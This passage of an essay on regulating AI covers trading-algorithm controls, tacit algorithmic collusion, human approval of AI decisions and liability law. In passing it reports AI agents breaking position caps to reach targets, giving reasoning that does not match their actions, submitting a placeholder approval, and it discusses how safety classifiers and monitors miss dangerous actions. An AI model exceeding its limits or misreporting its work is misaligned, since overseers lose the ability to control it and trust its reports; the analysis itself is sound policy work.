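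3. It adds up the fund's orders. If the broker has given the fund a $10 million limit, it blocks any order that would exceed the limit. The broker also needs a limit for all its trading together.
4. It checks legal requirements. For example, someone selling shares they don't own must normally have borrowed them, or have good reason to think they can.

The broker must also review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

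The rule can stay as it is when an AI chooses the trades. But each broker sees only its own customers' orders. If a thousand AI agents with different brokers all sell at once, the market could crash even if every order is within its limit.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In August 2012, an unchecked software release nearly ruined Knight Capital, a firm that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's order against the company, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), describes what happened.

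The New York Stock Exchange was about to start a new programme for small investors' orders, so Knight had to update the software that split up orders and sent them to exchanges. The new code was supposed to replace a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the switch that used to turn Power Peg on.

Power Peg used to count the shares it had traded and stop when an order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012, a technician installing the new code missed one of the eight servers. Knight had no two-person rule for installing this software, so nobody noticed.

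On 1 August, the switch turned on Power Peg on the eighth server. Without its counter, the program kept sending orders after the customers' orders had been filled. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight made 4 million trades in 45 minutes. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of others it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

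Several missing checks could have prevented this or limited the loss:

- Nothing compared the orders leaving the software with those entering it, although another Knight system knew that the customers' orders were complete.
- A price limit existed, but it didn't apply to orders that had arrived before the market opened, including these 212.
- The unwanted shares collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but exceeding the limit didn't block any orders.
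- Knight had no overall limit that could stop its trading automatically.
- Its systems sent staff 97 emails about a Power Peg error before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them.

Senior staff were also watching the positions grow on a monitoring screen, but the screen didn't display the limits or sound an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight's positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so a $2 million limit that blocked orders would have stopped the software in about a second. A person who noticed immediately but took a minute to switch it off would have let through 60 times as much.

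The staff had no written plan for an emergency, so they tried to repair the software while it was still trading. They made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which then began running Power Peg as well.

Knight's trading also affected other investors. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight was doing over half of the trading, so some people paid too much and others got a bargain. A company therefore can't justify dropping its limits by arguing that it bears its own losses.

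Before the accident, Knight had reviewed its safeguards by listing them and confirming that each one worked. It never considered what would happen if the order software failed. A reviewer who starts with the possible failures, as in the four steps described earlier, is more likely to find a missing safeguard. Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when it accidentally traded using test data, and had fixed little beyond that problem. After the accident, it paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first case under the Market Access Rule.

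An unwritten safeguard was also missing. A clerk told to buy the same shares for the thousandth time would probably have asked why.

### Europe's rules for trading algorithms

The EU regulates trading algorithms from their first test onwards. The table summarises *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which traders usually call RTS 6. Britain kept these rules when it left the EU.

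| Stage | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| Before launch | Test the algorithm away from the live market; get approval from a person whom senior managers have chosen; limit its orders, its positions and the number of markets it uses |
| Before each order | Block unusual prices, values and sizes; limit the number of messages; switch off a strategy that has repeated itself too many times |
| During trading | Have the trader in charge and an independent risk team monitor it; produce alerts within five seconds; be able to cancel all unfilled orders immediately |
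| Afterwards | Compare its records with those of exchanges and brokers; look for signs of manipulation; test once a year whether its systems can handle twice their recent peak |

The limit on repetition is meant to stop faults like Power Peg. Once a strategy has run a set number of times, the system shuts down until a designated member of staff turns it back on. The alerts and the kill switch are backups. At its average rate, Knight would have made about 7,400 trades in the five seconds allowed for an alert, and a kill switch cancels only unfilled orders.

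A company can let a blocked order through only in exceptional cases, after the risk team has checked it and a designated person has authorised it. This rule matters more with AI because some of the AI portfolio managers that Ling and colleagues tested broke their cap to reach a target. An agent must therefore not be able to raise its own limits.

Two parts of RTS 6 fit AI less well. One requires companies to retest an algorithm after a substantial update, but an algorithm that learns from every trade can change a lot within days of passing its test, without anybody updating it. A company could stop it from learning between tests, or limit how far its behaviour may drift before it needs another test.

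The testing rules also exempt software that only recommends trades for a person to carry out. The exemption was reasonable when the person studied each recommendation. A trader who accepts hundreds of them an hour is probably not checking much, so regulators should consider testing this kind of software too.

### Bans that depend on intent

Suppose a trader wants to sell some oil contracts at a high price. She places large orders to buy, other traders think demand is rising, and the price goes up. She then sells her contracts and cancels the buy orders. This trick is called spoofing. A 2010 US law bans it in futures markets and defines it as placing an order intending to cancel it before anyone can accept it.

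Honest traders cancel most of their orders too, because prices keep changing. Spoofers differ from them in intent. In 2015, a jury convicted the futures trader Michael Coscia of spoofing. A computer program had placed his orders, but its programmer could testify about what Coscia had asked for.

A learning algorithm might discover by trial and error that placing and cancelling large orders makes money. People who buy at the inflated price lose as much as they would if a human trader had done this deliberately, but prosecutors may find nobody who intended to manipulate the price.

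European law depends less on intent. RTS 6 requires companies to watch for manipulation as the EU's Market Abuse Regulation defines it. That definition includes orders likely to give a misleading impression of supply, demand or price, and it explicitly covers orders from algorithms. Motive still matters, because a trader can defend an order by showing a legitimate reason for it that fits accepted market practice.

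A rule based on effects protects the buyer better, but it needs a way to spare honest traders. It could apply to a pattern, such as an account repeatedly cancelling large buy orders just after making a smaller sale. It also seems unfair to imprison someone for what their software unexpectedly learned. The law could make the company repay the profits and correct the software whenever the pattern appears, and keep criminal penalties for people who planned it or ignored repeated warnings.

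### Collusion with no messages to read

In 2015, four large banks pleaded guilty to conspiring to manipulate currency prices. Some of their traders had coordinated in a chat room they called "The Cartel", and investigators could read their messages. Trading algorithms may be able to produce a similar result without exchanging messages.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market where a few algorithms repeatedly trade on private information about what an asset is worth. If they all trade cautiously, the price gives away less of what they know and they make more money between them. But each is tempted to trade aggressively while the others hold back. Economists often measure collusion on a scale from 0, for full competition, to 1, for a perfect cartel:

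*collusion = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (cartel profit − competitive profit)*

If traders would earn 100 under competition and 150 as a cartel, a profit of 130 gives a score of 0.6.

The algorithms in the simulation used Q-learning, a simple kind of trial-and-error learning. Each kept a table with an estimated value for every possible trade in every situation, and updated it after each trade:

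*new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + expected value of the next situation)*

Here *α*, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight given to the latest result. At first the algorithms mostly traded at random, and later they usually chose whichever trade had the highest estimate. They couldn't communicate and didn't know whom they were trading against. Even so, they earned more than they would have under competition across a wide range of market conditions.

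Dou and colleagues found two ways this could happen. When others did little random trading, the price revealed whether somebody had traded aggressively. The algorithms learned to trade cautiously after small price moves and aggressively after large ones. This works like a punishment for breaking an agreement, although the algorithms had never made one.

When there was more random trading, the algorithms learned badly. Suppose an algorithm values aggressive trading at 10 and cautious trading at 8, with *α* = 0.2, leaving aside the value of the next situation. An unlucky loss of 5 cuts the estimate for aggressive trading to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−5) = 7. The algorithm then switches to cautious trading and may never correct the estimate. A lucky profit of 25 would raise the estimate to 13, but the algorithm would keep trading aggressively and soon correct it. So mistakes that favour caution tend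 to last, and they are profitable if every algorithm makes them. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity".

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) objects that people can't collude without an agreement or an intention to do wrong. That is a fair point about the word "collusion", and it helps explain why existing competition law, which focuses on communication or shared intent, would probably not cover this behaviour. But the investors on the other side of these trades get a worse deal whether or not we call it collusion.

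A stronger reason for caution is that the result comes from a simulation with simple algorithms and a fixed set of informed traders. In a real market, a new competitor might notice the cautious trading and take the profits by trading more boldly.

Recording calls and chats is still worthwhile because people can collude too, but it would not reveal collusion between these algorithms, which sent no messages and whose "reasoning" was a table of numbers. To detect that, a regulator could require companies to run their algorithms against copies of themselves and check whether profits rise above the competitive level. This test is easiest in a simulation, where researchers can calculate that level. In real markets, regulators would have to estimate it.

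### What regulators say about AI agents

AI agents rarely make trades by themselves yet, at least in Britain. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) surveyed 196 British financial companies, 105 of which answered detailed questions about agents. Of those 105, 80% used agents to support people's decisions but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). No more than 9% used agents, or planned to within a year, for sensitive jobs such as executing trades. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide what to trade, according to a Financial Times report cited in 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026).

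British regulators are mostly applying existing rules. According to the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys, a 2025 FCA review found that companies had generally improved their governance of trading algorithms since 2018, but that its quality was uneven. In November 2026, the FCA published guidance on AI agents. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that the FCA is most worried about agents that move money or make investment decisions at speed, rather than only giving information. Companies must work out which of these activities need the FCA's authorisation. The FCA also intends to hold senior managers responsible for wrongdoing (*Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator*, The Star, 2025).

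Early in 2026, a committee of MPs criticised the regulators for a "wait and see" approach and called for stress tests designed for AI (BusinessWorld's *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say*). The Bank of England disagreed and told the committee that it was already running simulations, including tests of "herding", in which many traders do the same thing at once (Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026)).

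One of these projects, Logos, puts AI agents in charge of portfolios in a simulated market. The Bank is running it with the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Bank sees only limited use of agents in the most important financial functions so far, but wants safeguards to grow with the agents' authority. It also warns that agents could make a market less stable even if each one does what its owner intended. Limits on individual orders can't prevent that, so trading halts may become more important as companies hand more decisions to AI.

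In the US, the Market Access Rule applies to an AI agent's orders as it does to anyone else's. FINRA warned brokers in December 2025 about agents that act without human approval or exceed their authority. In June 2025, however, the SEC withdrew a proposal that would have required brokers and advisers to remove or neutralise conflicts of interest when they use predictive software. For example, an app might nudge customers to trade more often because the broker earns money from each trade. Existing duties to clients still apply.

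The EU's AI Act lists credit scoring among its high-risk uses but not trading, so RTS 6 and the Market Abuse Regulation remain the main safeguards. Under RTS 6, a company that buys its trading software is fully responsible for it and must know enough about it to comply with the rules, which could be difficult with AI. In the British survey, suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that companies considered most important, and only 24% of companies said they understood their suppliers' systems in depth, according to ifeng.com (凤凰网). Those figures cover all financial AI, not only trading. A company that can't explain how its agent chooses trades will also struggle to set sensible limits for it.

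## When a human approval should stay

Lawmakers and companies often respond to the risks of AI by asking for a *human approval*, meaning that a person must confirm an AI system's decision or be able to override it. The doctor who signs an insurer's refusals in California is one example. An approval catches no failings if the person approves everything, so a reviewer should ask, as with any other safeguard, which failings it catches and who gets hurt without it.

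### What European and British law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, companies must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, override them and stop them safely. Those people must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's answer.

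Article 14 requires human oversight to suit the risk and the system's autonomy. It doesn't require a person to approve every decision, so in some cases a company could have someone monitor the system and step in when necessary.

The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. A wrong match in those settings can get someone arrested or deported, so the waiver could remove the check for the people who most need it. Two people looking at the same blurry photograph may also make the same mistake.

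Companies don't have to comply with Article 14 yet. It was due to apply to high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force six days earlier postponed it, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, it will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI covered by Annex I, which deals with regulated products such as machinery.

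*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes ways regulators could check compliance, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether the oversight works. A checklist might ask whether the reviewer can override the system, and a company could truthfully answer yes even if no reviewer had ever done so.

Article 22 of Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects, such as an automatic refusal of credit. Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining automated decision-making* that a company may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the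 decision.

Article 22 still applies when an employee passes on the software's answer without thinking about it. It can also apply when another company calculates the score. In 2023, the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

In August 2026, the Dutch regulator fined Uber about €825 million under these rules over automated decisions about its drivers. The case followed a complaint that a French human rights group brought for more than 170 drivers, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). Uber says that its policies include human reviews and that it will appeal (Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*).

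Britain has moved away from a general restriction on automated decisions. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, whose relevant rules have applied in full since 5 February 2026, companies may usually let software make significant decisions alone. They must tell people about those decisions, let them comment and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, calls this a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*.

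The British approach mostly moves human review from before the decision to after it. Suppose a lender's software refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and the lender pays for ten hours of human review. If the reviewer checks every refusal, each gets 36 seconds. If the reviewer checks only complaints and 50 people complain, each complaint gets 12 minutes.

Suppose also that a 36-second check catches 20% of mistakes and a 12-minute check catches 90%. Giving everyone the short check corrects 20 mistakes. Giving only those who complain the long check corrects 27 if 30 of the wrongly refused people complain, but only 18 if 20 of them do. A right to challenge a decision can protect people better than a hurried approval, but only if enough of them use it. That right would have done little for the people in Michigan who never saw the questionnaires from the state's fraud software.

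British ministers can also define "meaningful human involvement" through regulations, with Parliament's agreement, so what counts may change. The ICO published draft guidance in March 2026. In November, its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the ICO's guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming".

### What a person can add

Of the roles that people play in an automated process, an approval mainly serves three: correcting mistakes, hearing challenges and answering for the decision.

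People correct AI systems when they understand what they are approving. Anthropic's Claude Code sometimes shows its user a plan before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Some of the rejected plans were presumably sound but not what the user wanted, which only the user could have known.

Whoever hears a challenge to a decision must be able to depart from the rule that produced it. Suppose a lender's software refuses a woman a loan because her income fell last year, when she was on maternity leave. If she complains and the same software reviews the same figures, it will probably refuse her again. A loan officer can see that a rule suited to people who have lost their jobs doesn't suit her.

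She may also want to know why the lender refused her. In February 2025, the EU's highest court ruled that companies must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. A company that wants to keep these secret has to put its case to a regulator or court. Software can write a fluent explanation, but *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points to evidence that the reasoning an AI agent gives may not be what drove its actions.

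People invent reasons for their decisions too, and software has the advantage that an investigator can change one fact, run the software again and see whether the answer changes. But the investigator may also ask why the lender thought the software was suitable and whether anyone had noticed the problem with maternity leave, and somebody at the lender has to be able to answer.

### Why approvals often catch little

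*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by Ben Green, argues that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. The requirement then makes a flawed system look acceptable. An agency could buy software that wrongly accuses people of fraud, have an official sign every accusation, and blame the official for the mistakes. Before the agency starts using the software, Green would make it justify using the software at all and show evidence that its form of oversight works.

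That rule seems right for buying software. It is less helpful once the software is in use, because a poor approval can still be better than none. Michigan's fraud accusations, for example, were wrong much more often when nobody had reviewed them.

Many human approvals involve little actual review. The ICO looked at employers who use software to score job applicants, and most of them believed that their managers made the decisions. But the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that managers often studied the high scorers and rejected the low scorers after barely looking at them. The rejected applicants therefore didn't get a human decision, though they had more reason to want one than the successful applicants did. The ICO says that employers must either involve a person meaningfully in the decision about every applicant or apply the legal safeguards for automated decisions.

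Even people who do look can be misled by the computer's answer. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with a chatbot's advice. For one group, they planted errors in the advice on three cases. That group scored about 73% on average, compared with 85% for the other group. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on using AI that included how to judge its answers critically.

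Experience only partly protects reviewers from wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify breast scans with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. A hospital could avoid some of these errors by having radiologists record their own opinion before they see the AI's suggestion.

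### Claude Code's permission prompts

Claude Code used to ask users for permission before running many commands, which could mean dozens or hundreds of prompts a day. Users accepted 93% of them, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and Anthropic later put the figure at 97%.

A high approval rate proves little by itself. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. So Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for what it described as a coding study and, partway through, swapped the text of one prompt for a clearly dangerous command. It then showed the same commands to a *classifier*, an AI model that decides whether to block a command. Anthropic published most of the figures in this table, and the rest are calculated from them.

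| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier caught 89%. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The classifier and the testers together would have caught 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so they would have been a poor backup for the commands it missed.

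The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real user, but they knew they were being evaluated, which probably made them more careful. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because agents that don't stop to ask can do more work. Its figures from real use also favor the classifier but are weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval included a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. People who chose manual approval may have been doing different work.

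Many users had also stopped checking commands properly, or at all. By June 2026, 62% had at some point turned off the approval prompts or told Claude Code to stop asking about a kind of command. Without the classifier, their commands would often have run unchecked.

In August 2026, Anthropic made the classifier the default for individual subscribers and teams. When it blocks a command, Claude usually looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the approval prompts return. The classifier receives the user's messages and the proposed command but not Claude's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision.

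An earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real work at Anthropic. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" a proposed change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The user knows what they meant, so they are well placed to catch this kind of mistake.

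Anthropic therefore still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. One engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* uses the classifier for all his own coding but approves each step himself when Claude reviews a colleague's code. Keeping the approval seems reasonable in both cases, because there are fewer decisions and a mistake would affect other people.

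### Helping the reviewer or replacing the review

Mitchell and colleagues want companies to redesign oversight around what people can do. They argue that overseeing AI makes people worse at overseeing it. An agent works faster than its user can read, so the user falls back on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is right if it passes its tests. Meanwhile, the user does less of the work and gradually loses the skill needed to judge it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an earlier version of this problem in 1983, when she pointed out that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is for when it fails.

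Training could make this worse if developers treat every approval as a sign of good work, because an agent may then learn to write the confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired people approve.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest many remedies. Agents could present related actions together instead of one at a time. Employers could rotate reviewers, give them breaks, have them regularly do the job without AI, and stop setting them output targets. Nobody should approve work they benefit from.

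These suggestions draw on earlier research, but the paper doesn't test them together. Some of its evidence for the decline is indirect, such as a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a chatbot. Users may dislike the changes, since there is some evidence that people prefer systems that let them rely on AI too much.

Before a company buys or builds software, its staff may review the project's security, contracts and costs. In *The Last Human Gate*, Canale (2026) argues that the company needs a sound decision, the evidence for it and someone's authority behind it, but doesn't necessarily need a person to carry out the review. Software can replace the reviewer if it can see the relevant facts, does the review well enough and has permission to make the decision.

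Canale tested three AI models on 300 invented projects, each with five or six reviews. Gemini 3.8 Flash made the right decision in all 1,694 of its reviews that counted. It also had to list the problems and quote the evidence correctly. It met every requirement in 95% of reviews, but only 77% of projects had no review that fell short.

An ordinary program with the same rules and facts passed all 1,700 reviews. A company that can supply rules and facts in that form may need neither a person nor an AI model for such reviews. But the same software generated the rules and the correct answers, so the test measures how well the models follow rules and provides little evidence about professional judgement.

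Some of the models' mistakes would matter in a real company. GPT-5.6 Luna approved one project that lacked a required data-processing agreement. DeepSeek v4.1 Flash submitted a placeholder approval when the test forced it to finish, though it should have refused. Gemini asked 864 times for permission to approve projects conditionally, and the test system rejected 466 of those requests. The limits on an AI reviewer's authority should therefore be in a separate system that the reviewer can't overrule.

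Canale also shows why automating most reviews may save less work than it seems. Suppose software handles 80% of cases and passes the other 20% to people. If those cases used to take twice as long as the average, they made up 40% of the work. If they now take 50% longer, perhaps because someone has to work out what the software did, the remaining share of the original work is:

*0.2 × 2 × 1.5 = 0.6*

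Automating four fifths of the cases has then saved at most two fifths of the work.

The choice between Canale's position and that of Mitchell and colleagues depends largely on whether anyone can write down in advance what counts as a correct approval. A company can do this for a check such as whether a supplier has signed the data agreement, but not for everything an agent might try on a computer, which is what worries Mitchell and colleagues.

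Under Canale's approach, people would still handle the difficult cases but would no longer get practice on the easy ones. A company that automates the routine reviews should have its remaining reviewers do some of them by hand, and count those hours when it calculates its savings.

### Testing whether an approval is real

An approval should pass all five of these tests before anyone relies on it.

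| Test | What to check | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Whether reviewers spend longer on harder cases | Reviews get quicker but the approval rate stays the same |
| Information | Whether reviewers see the facts that could change the decision | They see only a score or the AI's summary |
| Skill | Whether reviewers can do the job without AI | They no longer do any of it themselves |
| Power to refuse | Whether a refusal changes the result without harming the reviewer | They have a target for the number of approvals |
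| Catch rate | What share of planted errors reviewers find | Nobody has measured it |

**Time.** A reviewer who makes 300 decisions in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has at most 90 seconds for each. The approval also has to come early enough to affect the decision. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, warn that some approval prompts appear only after the meaningful decision has been made. A person who approves the last step of a bank transfer may have had no say in who receives the money.

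Canale made two versions of a project with identical text in their 26 Word documents. A separate data file showed a different result for the supplier checks in each version, so the right decision was to approve one and send the other back. A reviewer who saw only the Word documents could not have judged both versions correctly, however skilled. A company can check for this problem by changing one important fact in a test case and seeing whether the reviewer's screen changes.

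The reviewer needs enough skill to recognise a wrong answer, which often means being able to produce the right one. Employers can test this by giving reviewers some cases without the AI's answer, which also lets them practise.

Reviewers need to be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding the software, according to 2019 ICO advice summarised in Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* reports that the Dutch regulator's 2025 draft guidance says reviewers must also override it when a case calls for it. If a refusal takes longer to write up than an approval, a bank that counts how many loans each officer processes an hour is penalising refusals.

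The **catch rate** is the most important test, because a reviewer can have time, information, skill and authority and still agree with everything. The company can plant known errors among the real cases, as Anthropic did, and make sure a missed one does no harm. It needs a fair number of them, because someone who misses one error in ten still has about a 4% chance of catching 30 in a row (0.9^30). A perfect score on 30 therefore only makes a miss rate above 10% unlikely. The company should also count how often reviewers wrongly refuse good decisions.

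Planted errors test only whether reviewers catch the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to plant. Mitchell and colleagues add that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse to judge staff. It would be fairer, and probably more useful, to treat a low catch rate as a sign that reviewers have too much to read.

If a lender's loan officers fail the test, it could let the software approve loans alone and have the officers spend all their time reviewing refusals, before the applicants hear the result. If the officers still catch almost no errors, the lender might do better with a second program in their place. An applicant who thinks both programs are wrong would still need a person who can review her case and change the decision.

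## Moving responsibility from the person to the company

A lorry driver who ignores red lights risks a fine, dismissal, the loss of their licence and, if somebody dies, prison. These penalties protect other people on the road because they give the driver a reason to be careful when nobody is watching. An automated driving system has no money, job or freedom to lose, so the penalties give it no reason to stop at a red light. Pedestrians still need it to stop, so somebody else, usually a company, has to answer for what it does.

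*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) explains why the usual ways of controlling people who act for others work badly on AI agents. Bonuses and fines rely on self-interest. Engineers could make an agent care about its own money, but it might then put that money ahead of its user's, which is the conflict of interest that the law tries to prevent in people. An agent that valued its freedom might respond to the threat of prison, but it might also resist being switched off.

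Kolt adds that AI agents often do harm through incompetence, not bad motives. Fining a customer service agent that invents a refund policy won't teach it the real one. This explanation is less complete now than it was in early 2025, because researchers have since found agents that could follow a rule but broke it to reach a target, as Ling and colleagues' portfolio managers did. A company chooses such targets, so it makes sense to penalise the company.

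Dismissing an AI is also pointless if the company replaces it with another copy of the same model. But taking away a dangerous driver's licence or sending them to prison keeps them off the road, even if the threat of punishment didn't deter them. Regulators can still keep dangerous software off the road by withdrawing permission to use it.

Closer monitoring only partly solves the problem. AI agents can keep much more detailed records than people do, but they may act too fast for anyone to follow, and a second AI monitoring the first can have the same weaknesses. Kolt points out that monitoring finds problems but doesn't penalise or prevent them. At Knight Capital, for example, nobody acted on the warning emails. O'Keefe and colleagues would design agents to obey the law, which would help, but somebody would still have to answer for an agent that broke it.

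### Liability without intent

Many laws depend on what somebody knew or meant. For example, an American politician who sues for defamation must show that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. A chatbot that falsely accuses a politician of a crime doesn't know anything in the legal sense, so a company might escape liability by letting a chatbot make the accusation.

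*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) suggests two ways to close this gap. Courts could presume that an AI program intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. They could also require the people who design and use the program to take reasonable care, whatever they intended. In the defamation case, a court would treat the chatbot more like a defective product than a careless journalist. It would ask whether the developer chose the training material carefully, tested for false accusations and warned users about them. Anyone who published the chatbot's answer would have a separate duty to check it.

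The main argument is that courts ask about a person's state of mind partly to protect freedom. If newspapers had to pay for every honest mistake, they might stop criticising politicians. Software has no such freedom to protect. But a developer afraid of liability might make its chatbot refuse all questions about politicians, which would block true answers as well as false ones. A court that asks what was reasonable can at least take that risk into account.

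Ayres and Balkin also argue that nobody should get "a reduced duty of care" by replacing a person with AI. A financial adviser who owes clients the highest standard of care would still owe it after handing the work to software. This seems right, because the client can lose the same savings either way.

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, are more willing to call an AI system's conduct intentional. They cite experiments in which agents stuck to goals and developed strategies, and propose factors for deciding when the law should treat such conduct as deliberate. This approach might suit agents that falsify records, but it would make little difference to most victims, because the software would not be expected to pay under either approach.

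It may still be unclear which company should pay. Suppose a clinic buys a triage system, uses it on children and misses a case of meningitis. The developer and the clinic may blame each other. Under the traditional law on agents, an employer tends to be less liable the more independently the agent works, so a company could reduce its liability by supervising its AI less. Kolt would instead ask who could have prevented the harm and who has the money to put it right. The developer should pay if it knew that the system was unreliable for children and didn't tell the clinic, but the clinic should pay if it ignored a warning.

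### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

After Uber's test car killed a woman in Tempe, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. The employee in the driver's seat later pleaded guilty to endangerment and got three years' probation. She was distracted, but Uber had removed two safeguards that might have prevented the crash.

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* divides responsibility much more explicitly. It defines the *user-in-charge* as a person who could take control of a self-driving car but isn't controlling it. While the system is driving, this person commits no offence because of how the car drives. For most other purposes, the law still treats them as the driver.

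| Matter | Who answers for it when the system is on |
|---|---|
| Speeding, signalling and careless driving | The company behind the system |
| Having a licence and being sober | The user-in-charge |
| Insurance, loads and children's seat belts | The user-in-charge |
| Tolls, and where the car stands after the user-in-charge leaves it | The user-in-charge |
| Switching the system on when the car is obviously in a dangerous state | The user-in-charge |
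| Driving after the car has asked the user-in-charge to take over and the time allowed has run out | Usually the user-in-charge |
| Problems on a journey with no user-in-charge | A licensed operator |

The division of responsibility mostly follows what the system and the user-in-charge can each do. The system can keep to the speed limit but can't fasten a child's seat belt. The user-in-charge has to be sober because the car may signal them to take over.

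Suppose a man falls asleep and misses that request. His immunity ends when the time runs out. But under the Act, the government must also require cars to deal safely with people who don't respond. If his car breaks that requirement, perhaps by swerving into another lane, he has immunity for the result. That is fair, because a company that tells people they needn't watch the road should expect some of them to fall asleep.

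Proving immunity could be harder. The accused person has to show that the system was driving, and the best evidence will usually be data that the company controls. The company may prefer to blame the person. The government can make companies collect and share data, and it should make sure that accused drivers can get theirs.

Every authorised car must have an *authorised self-driving entity*, the company responsible for keeping it safe and legal. A public register names this company, so a victim doesn't have to work out which supplier to blame. The company must be reputable, financially sound and competent. If a car can make whole journeys without a user-in-charge, a licensed operator also has to keep it roadworthy and deal with breakdowns, according to the Department for Transport's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*.

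The government may suspend or withdraw a car's authorisation after a single traffic offence. An authorisation can cover every car of the same type, so one decision can take all of them off the road. *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 revolutionising the future of transportation*, a summary by the law firm Ashfords, adds that companies can be fined and ordered to comply or to put things right.

However, the company doesn't commit a driving offence when its authorised software drives badly, even if somebody dies. The Act keeps prison for choices that people make. Anyone who uses a car without a driver, an authorised system or a licensed operator can get up to two years in prison, or life if the car kills someone. The Act also makes it a crime to give false information about safety, and treats the offence more seriously if somebody dies or is seriously injured. The threat of prison might change decisions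 like these, but it can't make the software better at detecting what is on the road.

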